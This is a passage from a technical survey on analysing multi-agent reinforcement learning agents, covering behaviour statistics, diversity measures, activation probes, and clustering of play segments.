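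The main limit of an expert-defined statistic is that it measures only behaviour the expert thought to look for. Baker and colleagues could explain the slight rise in box movement because they had seen the seekers surf on boxes. Someone who had only the graph would have had little reason to guess that surfing was the cause.

Once somebody has seen a seeker surf, though, the distance that seekers travel while standing on a box is a useful statistic. Researchers could calculate it for every recorded episode with very little computation, and see when surfing began, how common it became and whether it appeared in other training runs. Others could test their claims by applying the same definition to new recordings.

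### Testing the agents on new tasks

Baker and colleagues proposed measuring what agents can do outside the game, as an alternative to designing more statistics. They gave agents trained on hide-and-seek five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, and compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents trained to explore.

| Test | Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
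| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind a wall and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
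| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as agents from scratch, but slower to learn |

Three modest wins out of five is a mixed result. The failure on shelter construction is the most informative because that task is the most like building a fort, which these agents had practised for millions of episodes. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills are entangled with the original game and hard to reuse.

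The scores did not follow the six stages closely either. On lock and return, agents from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first. On object counting, agents from the first stage did best, and the ability later disappeared. On the two construction tasks, agents that had never learned to use tools did about as well as those that had. Researchers can therefore use transfer tests to compare training methods, but the tests are a poor substitute for statistics on what the agents do in their own game.

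### Measures for shared resources

Some statistics apply to a whole family of environments. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained agents to collect apples that grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. If the agents strip an area completely, nothing grows there again until the next episode. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another from the game for 25 steps. The researchers defined four measures for a group of $N$ agents in an episode of $T$ steps:

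$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_i R^i}{T}\right] \qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i}$$

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i\right] \qquad P = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_i \sum_t I(o^i_t)\right]}{T}$$

Efficiency, $U$, is the group's reward per step, where $R^i$ is the return of agent $i$. Equality, $E$, is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Sustainability, $S$, averages $t^i$, the mean step at which agent $i$ collects its apples, so it falls if the agents collect all the apples early. Peace, $P$, is the average number of agents in play, where $I$ equals 1 while an agent is in time-out.

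At the start of training, the agents wandered at random and collected plenty of apples. They then became so good at harvesting that they destroyed the supply, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as at the start. From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered and rose slightly above their original levels.

Peace fell steadily during the recovery because the agents were knocking each other out of the game, which left fewer of them to harvest at any moment. An analyst with only the other two measures could have mistaken this for learned restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies. *Gossip Agents* (2026), a study of reputation, likewise attributes sustainability in this game to the exclusion of competitors.

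Analysts also need to take care when comparing equality between groups of different sizes, because the lowest possible value depends on the number of agents. If two agents collect 30 and 10 apples, the formula above gives 0.75. If one of the two takes everything, it gives 0.5, the lowest value possible for two agents. If one agent in a group of 12 takes everything, it gives about 0.08.

Researchers still use all four measures. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) applies them to 12 agents whose rewards change during training and calculates them from the original rewards. Otherwise, doubling the reward for an apple would double efficiency even if no agent behaved differently.

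Researchers have also applied similar measures to language models that share a resource, beginning with *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). One of its measures is over-usage, the percentage of actions that take more than the resource can sustain. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent more power than the rest, and adds a per-capita version because the total doesn't show who is responsible. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest return and one of the most even distributions, but according to the study, the Gini coefficient is less reliable when agents eat few apples. If six agents eat three apples between them, equality can't exceed 0.5, even if no agent eats more than one.

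### Measuring differences between agents

A group can be efficient and peaceful whether its members all behave alike or each do something different. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, measure this by giving the same observation to every agent's policy and comparing the actions it would choose. The distance $d(i,j)$ between two agents is an average over many observations from recorded play. For each one, the researchers calculate the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability they would have to move, and how far, to turn one agent's distribution of actions into the other's. System Neural Diversity (SND) is the mean over all pairs of $n$ agents:

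$$\mathrm{SND} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(i,j)$$

In one of their tasks, four agents turn a rowboat, with two on each side. Each agent pushes with a force between −1 and 1, and the two sides have to push in opposite directions. Four of the six pairs of agents are on opposite sides and have a distance of 2, while the other two pairs are on the same side and have a distance of 0. The ideal SND is therefore 8/6, or about 1.33.

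SND can detect a change in behaviour that doesn't show in the return. Bettini and colleagues trained two agents to fly north together, one of which could shield the other from the wind. When the researchers added a headwind, the agents learned to fly one behind the other. After the wind stopped, the return went back to its earlier level, but SND stayed higher because the agents kept their formation. When the wind came back, they earned the maximum reward immediately. An analyst could have seen from SND alone that the agents' behaviour had changed, but not that they were flying in formation.

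SND can also miss differences that are obvious to a viewer. The hide-and-seek agents all share one policy, so they would choose the same actions given the same observations and memory, and their SND would be zero. Yet two hiders can push the seekers into a corner while the third follows at a distance, because each hider sees a different situation. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) adapts SND to robots that share a policy by adding each robot's capabilities to the observation. This version measures the effect of differences in the robots' capabilities, but not of differences in what they see.

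SND can also miss differences between agents that change roles during an episode. Suppose one agent attacks while the other defends, and they swap halfway through. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Büchi, Flageat and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an analyst averages each agent's policy over the whole episode, SND is zero, although the agents differed at every moment. The paper's replacement measure compares the behaviours in use at a given time, regardless of which agent performs them. But it gives the same value to a pair that swaps and a pair that never does, so an analyst who wants to know whether agents have fixed roles still has to track which agent performs each behaviour.

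Researchers now use SND to control training as well as to study its results. In the rowboat task, agents did best when Bettini and colleagues held SND at 1.33, and worse at 0.5 or 2. *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this technique by looking for the right SND target for each task. However, an SND value that researchers set themselves is not evidence that the agents found specialization useful.

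Rewarding a statistic may not improve the behaviour it stands for. When Liu and colleagues rewarded their football agents for kicking towards a teammate and for covering more of the pitch, most of the statistics hardly changed. The ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly, and the agents were weaker players overall.

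## Reading the agents' internal activations

Researchers can't tell from statistics on agents' behaviour alone what information the agents act on. Suppose a capture-the-flag agent turns back towards its base just after an opponent has taken the flag there. It may be responding to the theft, or it may turn back at that point in every game. An analyst with access to the agent's network can record its activations, the numbers it computes at each step, and check whether they differ when the flag is missing.

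Jaderberg and colleagues did this for their capture-the-flag agents. Each agent's network has a memory, a list of numbers that it updates during the game and uses to choose actions. The researchers saved these numbers along with the true state of the game, taken from the game engine.

### Forty yes-or-no questions

The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?" They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames before the recorded activations to 20 frames after (at most 1.3 seconds either way). This gave 200 features, and a program could work out the answers from the saved game states.

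For each feature, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the answer from the activations. Their probes used logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{yes} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations. Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, not the agent's network. The data covered 4.5 million game situations, the number one player encounters in 1,000 games.

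To test the probes, Jaderberg and colleagues divided the recordings into three groups of whole games, trained on two groups and tested on the third, then rotated the groups. Keeping games whole matters because an agent's successive steps are only a fifteenth of a second apart. If training and test moments came from the same games, a probe could do well by matching each test moment to a near-duplicate in the training data.

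They scored the probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random moment when the true answer is yes than to a random moment when it is no. Suppose two "yes" moments score 0.9 and 0.4, and three "no" moments score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The "yes" moment has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 83%. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

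The AUC was 91% for the feature "both flags are stray", meaning that both flags are lying away from their bases. It was 70% for a baseline agent trained only against copies of itself. The two agents also differed in network design and rewards, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

An AUC of 91% is good evidence that the activations carry information about the flags, but it doesn't make the probe a reliable flag detector. If both flags were stray in 1% of moments, a probe with this AUC might detect 83% of those moments and raise a false alarm in 17% of the others, so about 95% of its alarms would be false.

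The researchers repeated the analysis at several checkpoints in training. The probes could first read facts about the agent's own base, then facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later facts about tagging and the teammate's situation.

Some of this information was on the agent's screen, because the game shows every player the status of the flags. In one example, Jaderberg and colleagues traced which pixels affected a neuron that responded when an opponent held a flag. At first, the important pixels showed the opponent carrying the flag. Moments later, after a player had tagged that opponent and the flag had returned, the important pixels were in the on-screen status display. A successful probe for flag status may therefore show only that the network gets this information from the display.

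### Maps of activations and single neurons

The researchers also used t-SNE to map the activations, with each point representing one moment of play. They coloured the points by game situation, which combined the status of the flags, the type of room and whether the agent was waiting to re-enter the game. Points of the same colour formed clear patches. On the self-play agent's map, the patches were much less coherent, especially for flag possession.

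The patches suggest that the network responds differently in different situations, but their sizes and the gaps between them mean little. t-SNE sets a separate neighbourhood scale for each point, so a tight group and a loose one can look equally large. Maps of high-dimensional data can also be fragile. When Bergam and colleagues added one point at the overall average to data with two clear clusters, the clusters disappeared from the plot. An analyst can check a map by counting how many of each moment's nearest neighbours in the full list of activations have the same colour. The count should exclude neighbours from the same game, which may be close only because they are consecutive.

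To study single neurons, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 100 games against scripted bots. For each yes-or-no question about the game, an algorithm found the neuron whose activation best separated "yes" from "no" with a single threshold. They called the neuron distinctly selective if this split was correct in more than 97% of steps. Their main agent had four such neurons and the self-play agent had two. One of these neurons was active if and only if the agent's teammate held the flag. After 45,000 training games, this information was spread across many neurons, but by about 200,000 games a single neuron carried it.

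The 97% test is too easy to pass for rare events. If a teammate holds the flag in only 2% of steps, always predicting "no" is right 98% of the time. The researchers also plotted each selective neuron's values separately for different situations, and these plots are more convincing.

In all three analyses, algorithms set the probe weights, arranged the map and picked the neurons, while people wrote the questions, chose the colours and judged what the patches meant. If nobody writes a question about a strategy, the probes won't test for it. Expert-defined statistics have the same limitation. An analyst who tries 20 ways of colouring a map will probably find one that looks meaningful by chance. Choosing the colours before seeing the map, or checking the pattern on new games, guards against this.

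### What football agents' activations add

A useful control is to train the same probe on the agent's raw observations. Liu and colleagues did this for 44 features of simulated football, using 500,000 moments from 512 games. They trained one linear probe on the observations from five consecutive steps and another on the activations in the network's memory, then trained a small neural network on the same activations. The scores below are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on "yes" moments and the accuracy on "no" moments, so guessing gives 0.50.

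| Feature | Linear probe on observations | Linear probe on activations | Neural network on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player is on the ground | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Player is closest to the ball | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Player is shooting | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Player is dribbling | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Teammate is on the ground | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Opponent is on the ground | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

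The observations include the players' positions, but a linear probe can't calculate and compare distances to find which player is closest to the ball. The agent's network apparently does much of this calculation. However, it makes other players' falls harder for a probe to read. Liu and colleagues suggest that a teammate's fall may matter less to the agent's behaviour, which is plausible, but the probes don't test it.

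The neural network did better on dribbling, and *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of a network trained on poker, also found that a two-layer probe was more accurate than a linear one. But a more flexible probe can do some of the calculation itself, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what the agent's network has computed.

Liu and colleagues split their data into training and test sets by individual step, not by whole game. Steps are 30 milliseconds apart, and the sample contained about two thirds of all the steps in those games, so many test steps had near-duplicates in the training data. This could have raised all three scores, and the most flexible probe had the most opportunity to memorise.

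They also used probes to predict features of the game at later moments. They compared five agents from one population, with Elo ratings from 800 to 1,250, and found that predictions from the stronger agents' activations were more accurate. They found the same pattern when they compared the top three agents from each of four training schemes.

This is weaker evidence of foresight than it may seem. Stronger agents may play more orderly games, in which the next few seconds are easier to predict from any information. Some of the events, such as shots, are the agent's own actions, so a probe may be detecting a kick that the network is about to produce. An analyst could separate these explanations by running the same recordings through every agent's network and comparing the results with predictions from the raw observations.

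### When AlphaZero acquired human chess concepts

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used the same recordings throughout. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without imitating human games. Its network proposes moves and evaluates positions, and a search algorithm uses its outputs to explore possible continuations.

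The researchers defined a concept as any number that a program can calculate from a chess position. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written formulas for features like king safety and piece mobility. The researchers added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has a fork (an attack on two pieces at once). They then trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many checkpoints.

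Each layer has 16,384 activations, so a probe could easily overfit. For concepts with continuous values, training minimised

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (w \cdot z_n + b - c_n)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1 + \lambda |b|$$

where $z_n$ is the list of activations for position $n$ and $c_n$ is the true value of the concept. The $\lambda$ terms penalise large weights and push most of them to zero, so the probe relies on a small part of the layer. The researchers typically trained on 100,000 positions from human games and tested on 30,000 others. They measured success by $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always gives the average.

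Early in training, Stockfish's overall score for a position was very hard to predict from the network's activations. Accuracy began to rise substantially after 16,000 training steps. By 64,000 steps, $r^2$ exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards, and it levelled off at about 128,000 steps. Many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps. A second training run showed much the same pattern.

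A linear probe could read each player's piece count from the raw input at every stage, so finding that count in the network is not evidence that the network learned it. However, the difference between the two players' piece counts became predictable only after training.

The researchers also fitted a simple formula that predicts AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the concepts. Material (the value of the pieces on the board) began to matter at 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, reached similar conclusions by studying 100 games from each of three pairings of checkpoints. He did this before he saw the other quantitative results. He thought the main improvement between 16,000 and 32,000 steps was in judging material, and between 32,000 and 64,000 in king safety. His judgement is good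 supporting evidence because he based it on the moves played, not on activations.

In each of the 12 positions where the probe's score for White most exceeded Stockfish's, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for this because its search follows exchanges to the end, whereas AlphaZero's network has to do some of that looking ahead itself.

Probe accuracy for some concepts, including threats, peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. The network may use this information and then discard it, or convert it into a form that a linear probe can't detect. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn that a t-SNE map of only the last layer may miss important information.

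A fixed set of positions works well when the concept depends only on the position. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The concepts in this study depend on the agent's behaviour, so the researchers needed new data for each checkpoint. A change in probe accuracy between checkpoints could therefore partly reflect a change in how the agent played.

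Researchers have also tried to find concepts without writing a list first. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted candidate concepts from AlphaZero's activations. It checked that another AI agent could learn them and that they were new compared with human games. Four leading grandmasters then studied example positions. Sparse autoencoders rewrite activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Playing Dumb* (2026) used them on a chess network but still relied on 93 labelled concepts to check the result.

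### Predictions that come too late

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used probes to study whether simulated cars' policies anticipate what other vehicles will do, a question that matters in any multi-agent setting. The policies were trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. Each probe had to predict which square of an 8-by-8 grid another vehicle would occupy 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds later.

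The researchers could predict other vehicles' movements better from the activations than from the raw inputs, but mostly when the movements were simple. With more training data, the networks became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but not at identifying the ones that mattered most for safety. In near-collisions, the correct prediction often appeared too late. This weakness did not show in the driving scores. The reinforcement-learning policy covered 99% of the distance to its goal, yet its advantage over the imitation policy in predicting other vehicles shrank as the researchers trained both on more scenes.

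Jeon and colleagues then edited the activations to correct wrong predictions about other vehicles, and used a second probe to decode the car's own planned path before and after. In one case, the car should have driven straight beside another vehicle, but the decoded plan curved away. After the correction, the plan became straighter. This is good evidence that the network's information about other vehicles affects its plan. It is weaker evidence about how the car would steer, because they measured the plan with a probe.

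### Readable information that the policy doesn't use

A probe can detect information that the policy ignores. Suppose a corridor robot's network contains two numbers, the distance to its partner and the brightness of the floor, and the robot steps aside whenever the distance is below 4. A probe can read the brightness perfectly, even though the brightness has no effect on what the robot does.

One way to address this is to add tests of behaviour. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied AlphaZero agents that play Hex, in which two players fill cells and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. For each of nine concepts, the researchers trained probes on 2,500 boards. As a control, they trained more probes on the same boards with the cells consistently shuffled, which kept the information but destroyed its meaning in Hex. They counted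 only accuracy above that of the control probes. Then they built 100 boards per concept to test whether the agent could use the concept.

By the end of training, the agent could use all the concepts that help connect pieces. But it still wasted moves in 25% of tests that included a "dead" cell, which can't affect the outcome. Probes for such concepts were also less successful. Results on the behavioural tests began to improve before the probe results did, probably because the agent's search found good moves before its network had learned to represent the concepts. An agent may therefore be able to use a concept even if a probe for it fails. Lovering and colleagues did not change any activations, and they acknowledge that their results don't establish a causal link.

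A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether behaviour changes. If $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the analyst can replace the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

This test can also mislead. If the corridor was usually brighter when the robots were far apart, the brightness probe might have the direction (0.6, 0.8), which mixes distance and brightness. Removing that direction from a state with distance 5 and brightness 0 gives (3.2, −2.4). The distance is now below 4, so the robot steps aside, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the robot was using brightness. She should check that probes for other facts still give the same answers after the change. McGrath and colleagues also point out that an intervention can push the network into a state that never occurs in normal play, with incoherent results.

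With several agents, the analyst also has to let the game continue after changing an agent's activations. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that one changed action alters the history on which later decisions depend. Its method therefore regenerates the play that follows after removing a direction from a language model's activations.

Similar activations can also lead to different behaviour. Two states of the corridor robot with distances of 3.9 and 4.1 would be close together on almost any map of activations, but the robot steps aside in only one of them. Separate training runs are even harder to compare, because activations at the same position in two networks can carry unrelated information. An analyst can compare how accurately probes read a given fact from each network, but can't simply put both networks' raw activations on one map and treat the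 distance between points as a difference in strategy.

All these methods require access to the network, which an analyst may not have for another team's agents and never has for people. Jaderberg and colleagues could record their own agents' activations, but to compare the agents with human players they had to use recordings of play, which they divided into two-second segments and clustered.

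## Clustering short segments of play

In a single game of capture the flag, an agent may guard its base, follow a teammate and chase an opponent. An algorithm that grouped whole games would mix these behaviours together, so Jaderberg and colleagues grouped two-second segments instead. Their procedure works as a recipe:

1. Record 1,000 games for each agent under study, with two copies of it playing against two scripted bots. Cut each copy's play into segments of 30 steps.
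2. Describe each step by 56 yes-or-no features, which a program works out from the true state of the game.
3. Train a variational autoencoder to compress each segment into a latent vector of 128 numbers.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture of 32 clouds to 400,000 of these vectors, and assign each segment to one cloud. The segments in a cloud form a behaviour cluster.
5. Watch examples from each cluster and name the behaviour.

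The features describe the game from the agent's point of view:

| What the features record | Number of features |
|---|---|
| Whether each other player, base and flag is within a set distance | 7 |
| Whether the agent, its teammate or an opponent has captured, dropped, picked up or returned a flag | 12 |
| Whether the agent has tagged someone or an opponent has tagged it | 4 |
| What type of room the agent is in | 4 |
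| Which other players it can see | 5 |
| Which other players are in the same room | 5 |
| Whether it can see each base | 4 |
| Where each flag is, who holds it and whether the agent can see it | 13 |
| Whether the agent is waiting to re-enter the game | 2 |

A segment contains 30 × 56 = 1,680 values, but most of them barely change from one step to the next, so they compress well. The encoder and decoder are recurrent networks, which process the steps in order, so a segment's vector can depend on whether the agent enters a room before or after it sees an opponent.

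Each cloud in the mixture could stretch along any of the 128 axes but could not tilt. This restriction makes the fitting much easier, because it reduces the numbers needed to describe a cloud's shape from 8,256 to 128. However, a behaviour whose vectors form a slanted shape may need several clouds, which the analyst will then see as several clusters.

The researchers combined all the agents' games before training the autoencoder. If they had clustered each agent's play separately, cluster 7 for one agent might have been unrelated to cluster 7 for another.

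### What the researchers found

Jaderberg and colleagues counted how often three of the 32 clusters occurred over the 450,000 training games. In one, opponent-base camping, an agent waits in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Agents discovered this early in training, but only those whose networks combined a fast and a slow memory. The same counts showed that teammate following rose and then fell.

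Home-base defence became more common towards the end of training. The training method adjusted each agent's rewards for various events, and by then it had roughly doubled the penalty for letting opponents capture a flag. This larger penalty could well explain the extra defending, although both trends come from one population of agents and many other things changed over the same period.

Opponent-base camping is a well-known tactic among human players. An algorithm with no examples of the tactic put it in its own cluster, which is reassuring, but this is weaker evidence that the method can find strategies nobody has seen before.

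### Behavioural fingerprints

If an analyst counts how often an agent's segments fall into each cluster, she gets a histogram that Jaderberg and colleagues call a behavioural fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, $p$ and $q$, they used the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p,q) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\sqrt{p_k} - \sqrt{q_k}\right)^2}$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the two players' shares of segments in cluster $k$. The distance is 0 for identical fingerprints and 1 for players with no clusters in common. Suppose one agent spends 50% of its time defending, 30% following and 20% camping, while another spends 20%, 30% and 50%. The square roots of their shares differ by about 0.26 for defending and camping (0.707 and 0.447) and by 0 for following, so the distance is $\sqrt{(0.26^2 + 0.26^2)/2}$, or about 0.26.

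The square roots give extra weight to rare behaviours. A behaviour that goes from 0% to 2% adds about 100 times as much to the sum as one that goes from 50% to 52%. This helps researchers notice a new strategy, but it also magnifies mistakes in clusters with few segments.

The human players' fingerprint was most similar to that of the agents after 200,000 training games, less than halfway through training. The agents may have become more like people and then less so, but a fingerprint also depends on the opponents, since a player who faces weak bots has less need to defend. Each of the 40 people played two games against the scripted bots and seven in which their teammates and opponents were a mixture of people and agents. If the human fingerprint includes those seven games, part of the difference between the human and agent fingerprints may come from having different teammates and opponents.

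Fingerprints also leave out the order of events. An agent that always defends after a capture and one that defends at random moments can have the same fingerprint. But Jaderberg and colleagues kept the sequence of clusters for each game, so an analyst could count how often one cluster follows another.

By 2018 an algorithm was already grouping the capture-the-flag segments, so Omidshafiei and colleagues are only partly right to complain that earlier researchers often detected clusters of behaviour by hand. Researchers did choose the features and name the clusters by hand, and the features influenced which names were possible. "Home-base defence" and "teammate following" are easy clusters to find when the input already records whether the agent is in its home base and whether its teammate is in view.

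### A method from the study of mice

Jaderberg and colleagues based their approach on models of mouse behaviour. Wiltschko, Johnson and colleagues filmed mice from above with a depth camera for *Mapping Sub-Second Structure in Mouse Behavior* (2015). They noticed that a mouse's posture changes slowly for a moment and then abruptly, which divides the recording into blocks averaging about 350 milliseconds. They fitted several models to the recordings and tested how well each predicted new data.

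The best model gives each type of behaviour its own equation of motion. In a simplified version, the posture $x_t$ depends on the posture one frame earlier:

$$x_t = A_k x_{t-1} + b_k + \text{noise}$$

where $k$ is the current behaviour. The model also has a table of probabilities for which behaviour follows which. Suppose $x$ is the mouse's height in centimetres, with $A = 0.8$ for both of two behaviours, $b = 2$ for rearing up and $b = 0.4$ for staying low. From a height of 2, the rearing equation predicts 3.6, then 4.9, then 5.9, while the other predicts that the mouse stays at 2. If the recorded heights are 2, 2, 3.5 and 5, the model places the boundary after the second frame, where rearing becomes the better explanation.

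The boundaries therefore depend on the movement, whereas Jaderberg and colleagues cut play every two seconds. Wiltschko and colleagues also let the model infer the number of behaviours, and it found about 60 that the mice used reliably.

The strongest argument for borrowing from this work is that the model revealed a behavioral difference nobody had reported. Mice with two faulty copies of a gene called *Ror1β* have an obvious waddle, while those with one faulty copy look normal. The model showed that mice with one faulty copy paused more often than normal mice. The comparison involved only six of these mice and three normal littermates, although the littermates behaved much like 25 other normal mice.

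The mouse data also show why the order of behaviours matters. When the researchers introduced the smell of a fox, the mice froze. The model could describe this without new behaviours, because the mice used some existing ones more or less often and combined them in new sequences. The most common sequence of three freezing behaviours occurred 17 times in 480 minutes without the smell and 716 times in 300 minutes with it, which is about 67 times as often per minute.

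### How long a segment should be

If an analyst cuts play into two-second segments at fixed times, a one-second action has a 50% chance of being split between two of them. She could start a new two-second segment every half second, so that at least one always contains the whole action. But this gives her four times as many segments, and most of each segment repeats the one before.

Segments can also be too short to show a strategy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that their foraging agents first explored in widening loops and later went straight back to food they had found. A few steps of walking look much the same in both phases, so clustering short segments would not reveal this change of strategy.

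Chen (2026), in *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline*, measured how much the length matters. Chen summarised the movements of mice over periods of different lengths, using simple statistics such as means and histograms, and then used a linear classifier to predict labels from these summaries. For pairs of mice, the labels were social behaviours that lasted one or two seconds. For groups of three, they were the strain of the mice and whether the lights were on, which stayed the same for a whole clip.

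| Periods in the summary | Score for pairs | Score for groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 45.9 | 68.7 |
| Current frame, 0.5 and 2 seconds | 82.0 | 71.1 |
| 8 seconds, 30 seconds and whole clip | 66.7 | 82.9 |
| All of these | 79.7 | 83.1 |

For pairs, using all the lengths together scored only slightly below the best choice. An analyst who doesn't know how long the interesting behaviours last could therefore include several lengths without lowering the score much.

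*Elucidating the Hierarchical Nature of Behavior with Masked Autoencoders* (Stoffl, Bonnetto and colleagues, 2024) introduces hBehaveMAE, a network that represents behavior at several time scales at once. It learns by filling in hidden parts of a recording of movement. Its lower levels are better at representing fine movements, while its higher levels represent longer actions and activities.

Chen's statistics, which involve no trained network, scored 1.4 to 4.3 points higher than hBehaveMAE on all four collections of recordings where Chen compared them. The result depends partly on the classifier, since hBehaveMAE did better for a simulated basketball player when the classifier was more flexible than a linear one. These tests measure how well a classifier can recover labels that people have already chosen, so they don't show which method would produce better clusters. Even so, an analyst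 should try simple statistics before training an autoencoder on segments of play.

Researchers still have to choose a time scale when a model finds the boundaries automatically. *Keypoint-MoSeq* (Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues, 2024) adapts the mouse model to ordinary video, in which software tracks points on the animal's body. Its "stickiness" setting controls how readily the model switches between behaviours, and the user sets it to match the expected time scale.

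Earlier versions of the model switched between behaviours far too often on such data, because they treated small errors in the tracked positions as changes in behaviour. Smoothing the positions didn't solve the problem, since it also blurred real changes. Weinreb and colleagues therefore had their model estimate the tracking errors separately from the movement. They also tested three methods that cluster individual frames by the movement around them. With these methods, a typical behaviour lasted 33 to 100 milliseconds, compared with about 400 for their own model. One of the three switched between behaviours five to ten times while a mouse reared up once.

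Recordings from a game engine have no tracking errors, but features based on thresholds can cause similar problems. If an agent hovers around the distance where "near the flag" changes from yes to no, the feature may flip several times a second even though the agent barely moves. The analyst could avoid this by using the distance itself, or by requiring a larger change before the feature flips back.

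### Which features, and how many clusters

Chen's results also depended heavily on the description of each moment. For pairs of mice, describing positions and speeds relative to each animal's own body instead of the camera raised the score by 20.7 points. Relative to the camera, the same action looks different whenever the animal faces another way. The capture-the-flag features avoid this problem by describing rooms, flags and players relative to the agent, which is essential when each game takes place on a new map.

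But those features include no speeds and no record of the agent's movement commands. An agent that circles the opponents' flag stand and one that stands still beside it could have identical features, so no clustering algorithm could separate them. Similarly, if an analyst of hide-and-seek recorded only whether a seeker was near a box, the algorithm could not distinguish box surfing from standing next to a box.

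The number of clusters limits what an algorithm can find even when the features are good. Suppose an agent uses a strategy for two seconds in one game out of every hundred. Each game has 150 segments, so a random sample of 400,000 segments would contain about 27 examples. A mixture of 32 clouds has an average of 12,500 segments per cloud, and using one cloud for those 27 examples would improve the fit very little. Adding clusters might help, but the algorithm would probably split a large common behaviour long before it separated out the rare one.

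Splitting one behaviour across several clusters can produce false trends. For example, an agent's defending might rise from 10% to 12% of play while the algorithm divides it into two clusters, one with the teammate in view and one without. If the first cluster falls from 10% to 6% of play and the second rises from 0% to 6%, an analyst who tracks only the first will report that defending has declined. The reported fall in teammate following may be false for the same reason, since agents that followed from further away might have moved into another cluster. Once a behaviour has a name, a good check is to define it and count it directly, as Liu and colleagues did with passes in football.

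When a model infers the number of clusters, the result can still vary between studies. Weinreb and colleagues found 25 behaviours in mice exploring an open arena, while Wiltschko and colleagues found about 60 in a similar setting, using different recordings and a different model. Neither number is a fixed property of mice. The 32 clusters in capture the flag are even less a fixed property of the agents, because the researchers chose that number themselves. Weinreb and colleagues also got slightly different segments each time they ran their model from another random seed, so an analyst has to test whether the clusters are stable.

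### Finding segments and attributing actions to them

Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, apply similar ideas to recordings of reinforcement-learning agents. Their network takes sequences of up to 60 states and actions and replaces the latent vector for each step with the nearest entry in a learned list of 16 or 128 codes. It then predicts the states that follow.

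Similar moments can still receive different codes, so the researchers group the codes. They treat each code as a point in a graph and link codes according to how often one follows the other and how far apart their vectors are. An algorithm called spectral clustering then divides the graph into groups, with strong links within each group and weak links between groups. A behaviour is a run of steps whose codes belong to the same group, so its length can vary.

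The published formula for the strength of a link has a problem:

$$w_{ij} = \mathrm{Count}(c_i \to c_j) + \lambda \lVert c_i - c_j \rVert^2$$

Rishav and colleagues intend the second term to keep similar codes together, but the term grows with the distance between the codes' vectors. If $\lambda$ is 0.4 and two codes never follow each other, their link has strength 0 when their vectors are identical and 1.6 when they are 2 apart. Anyone who reuses the method should replace this term with one that shrinks with distance, such as $\lambda e^{-\lVert c_i - c_j \rVert^2}$.

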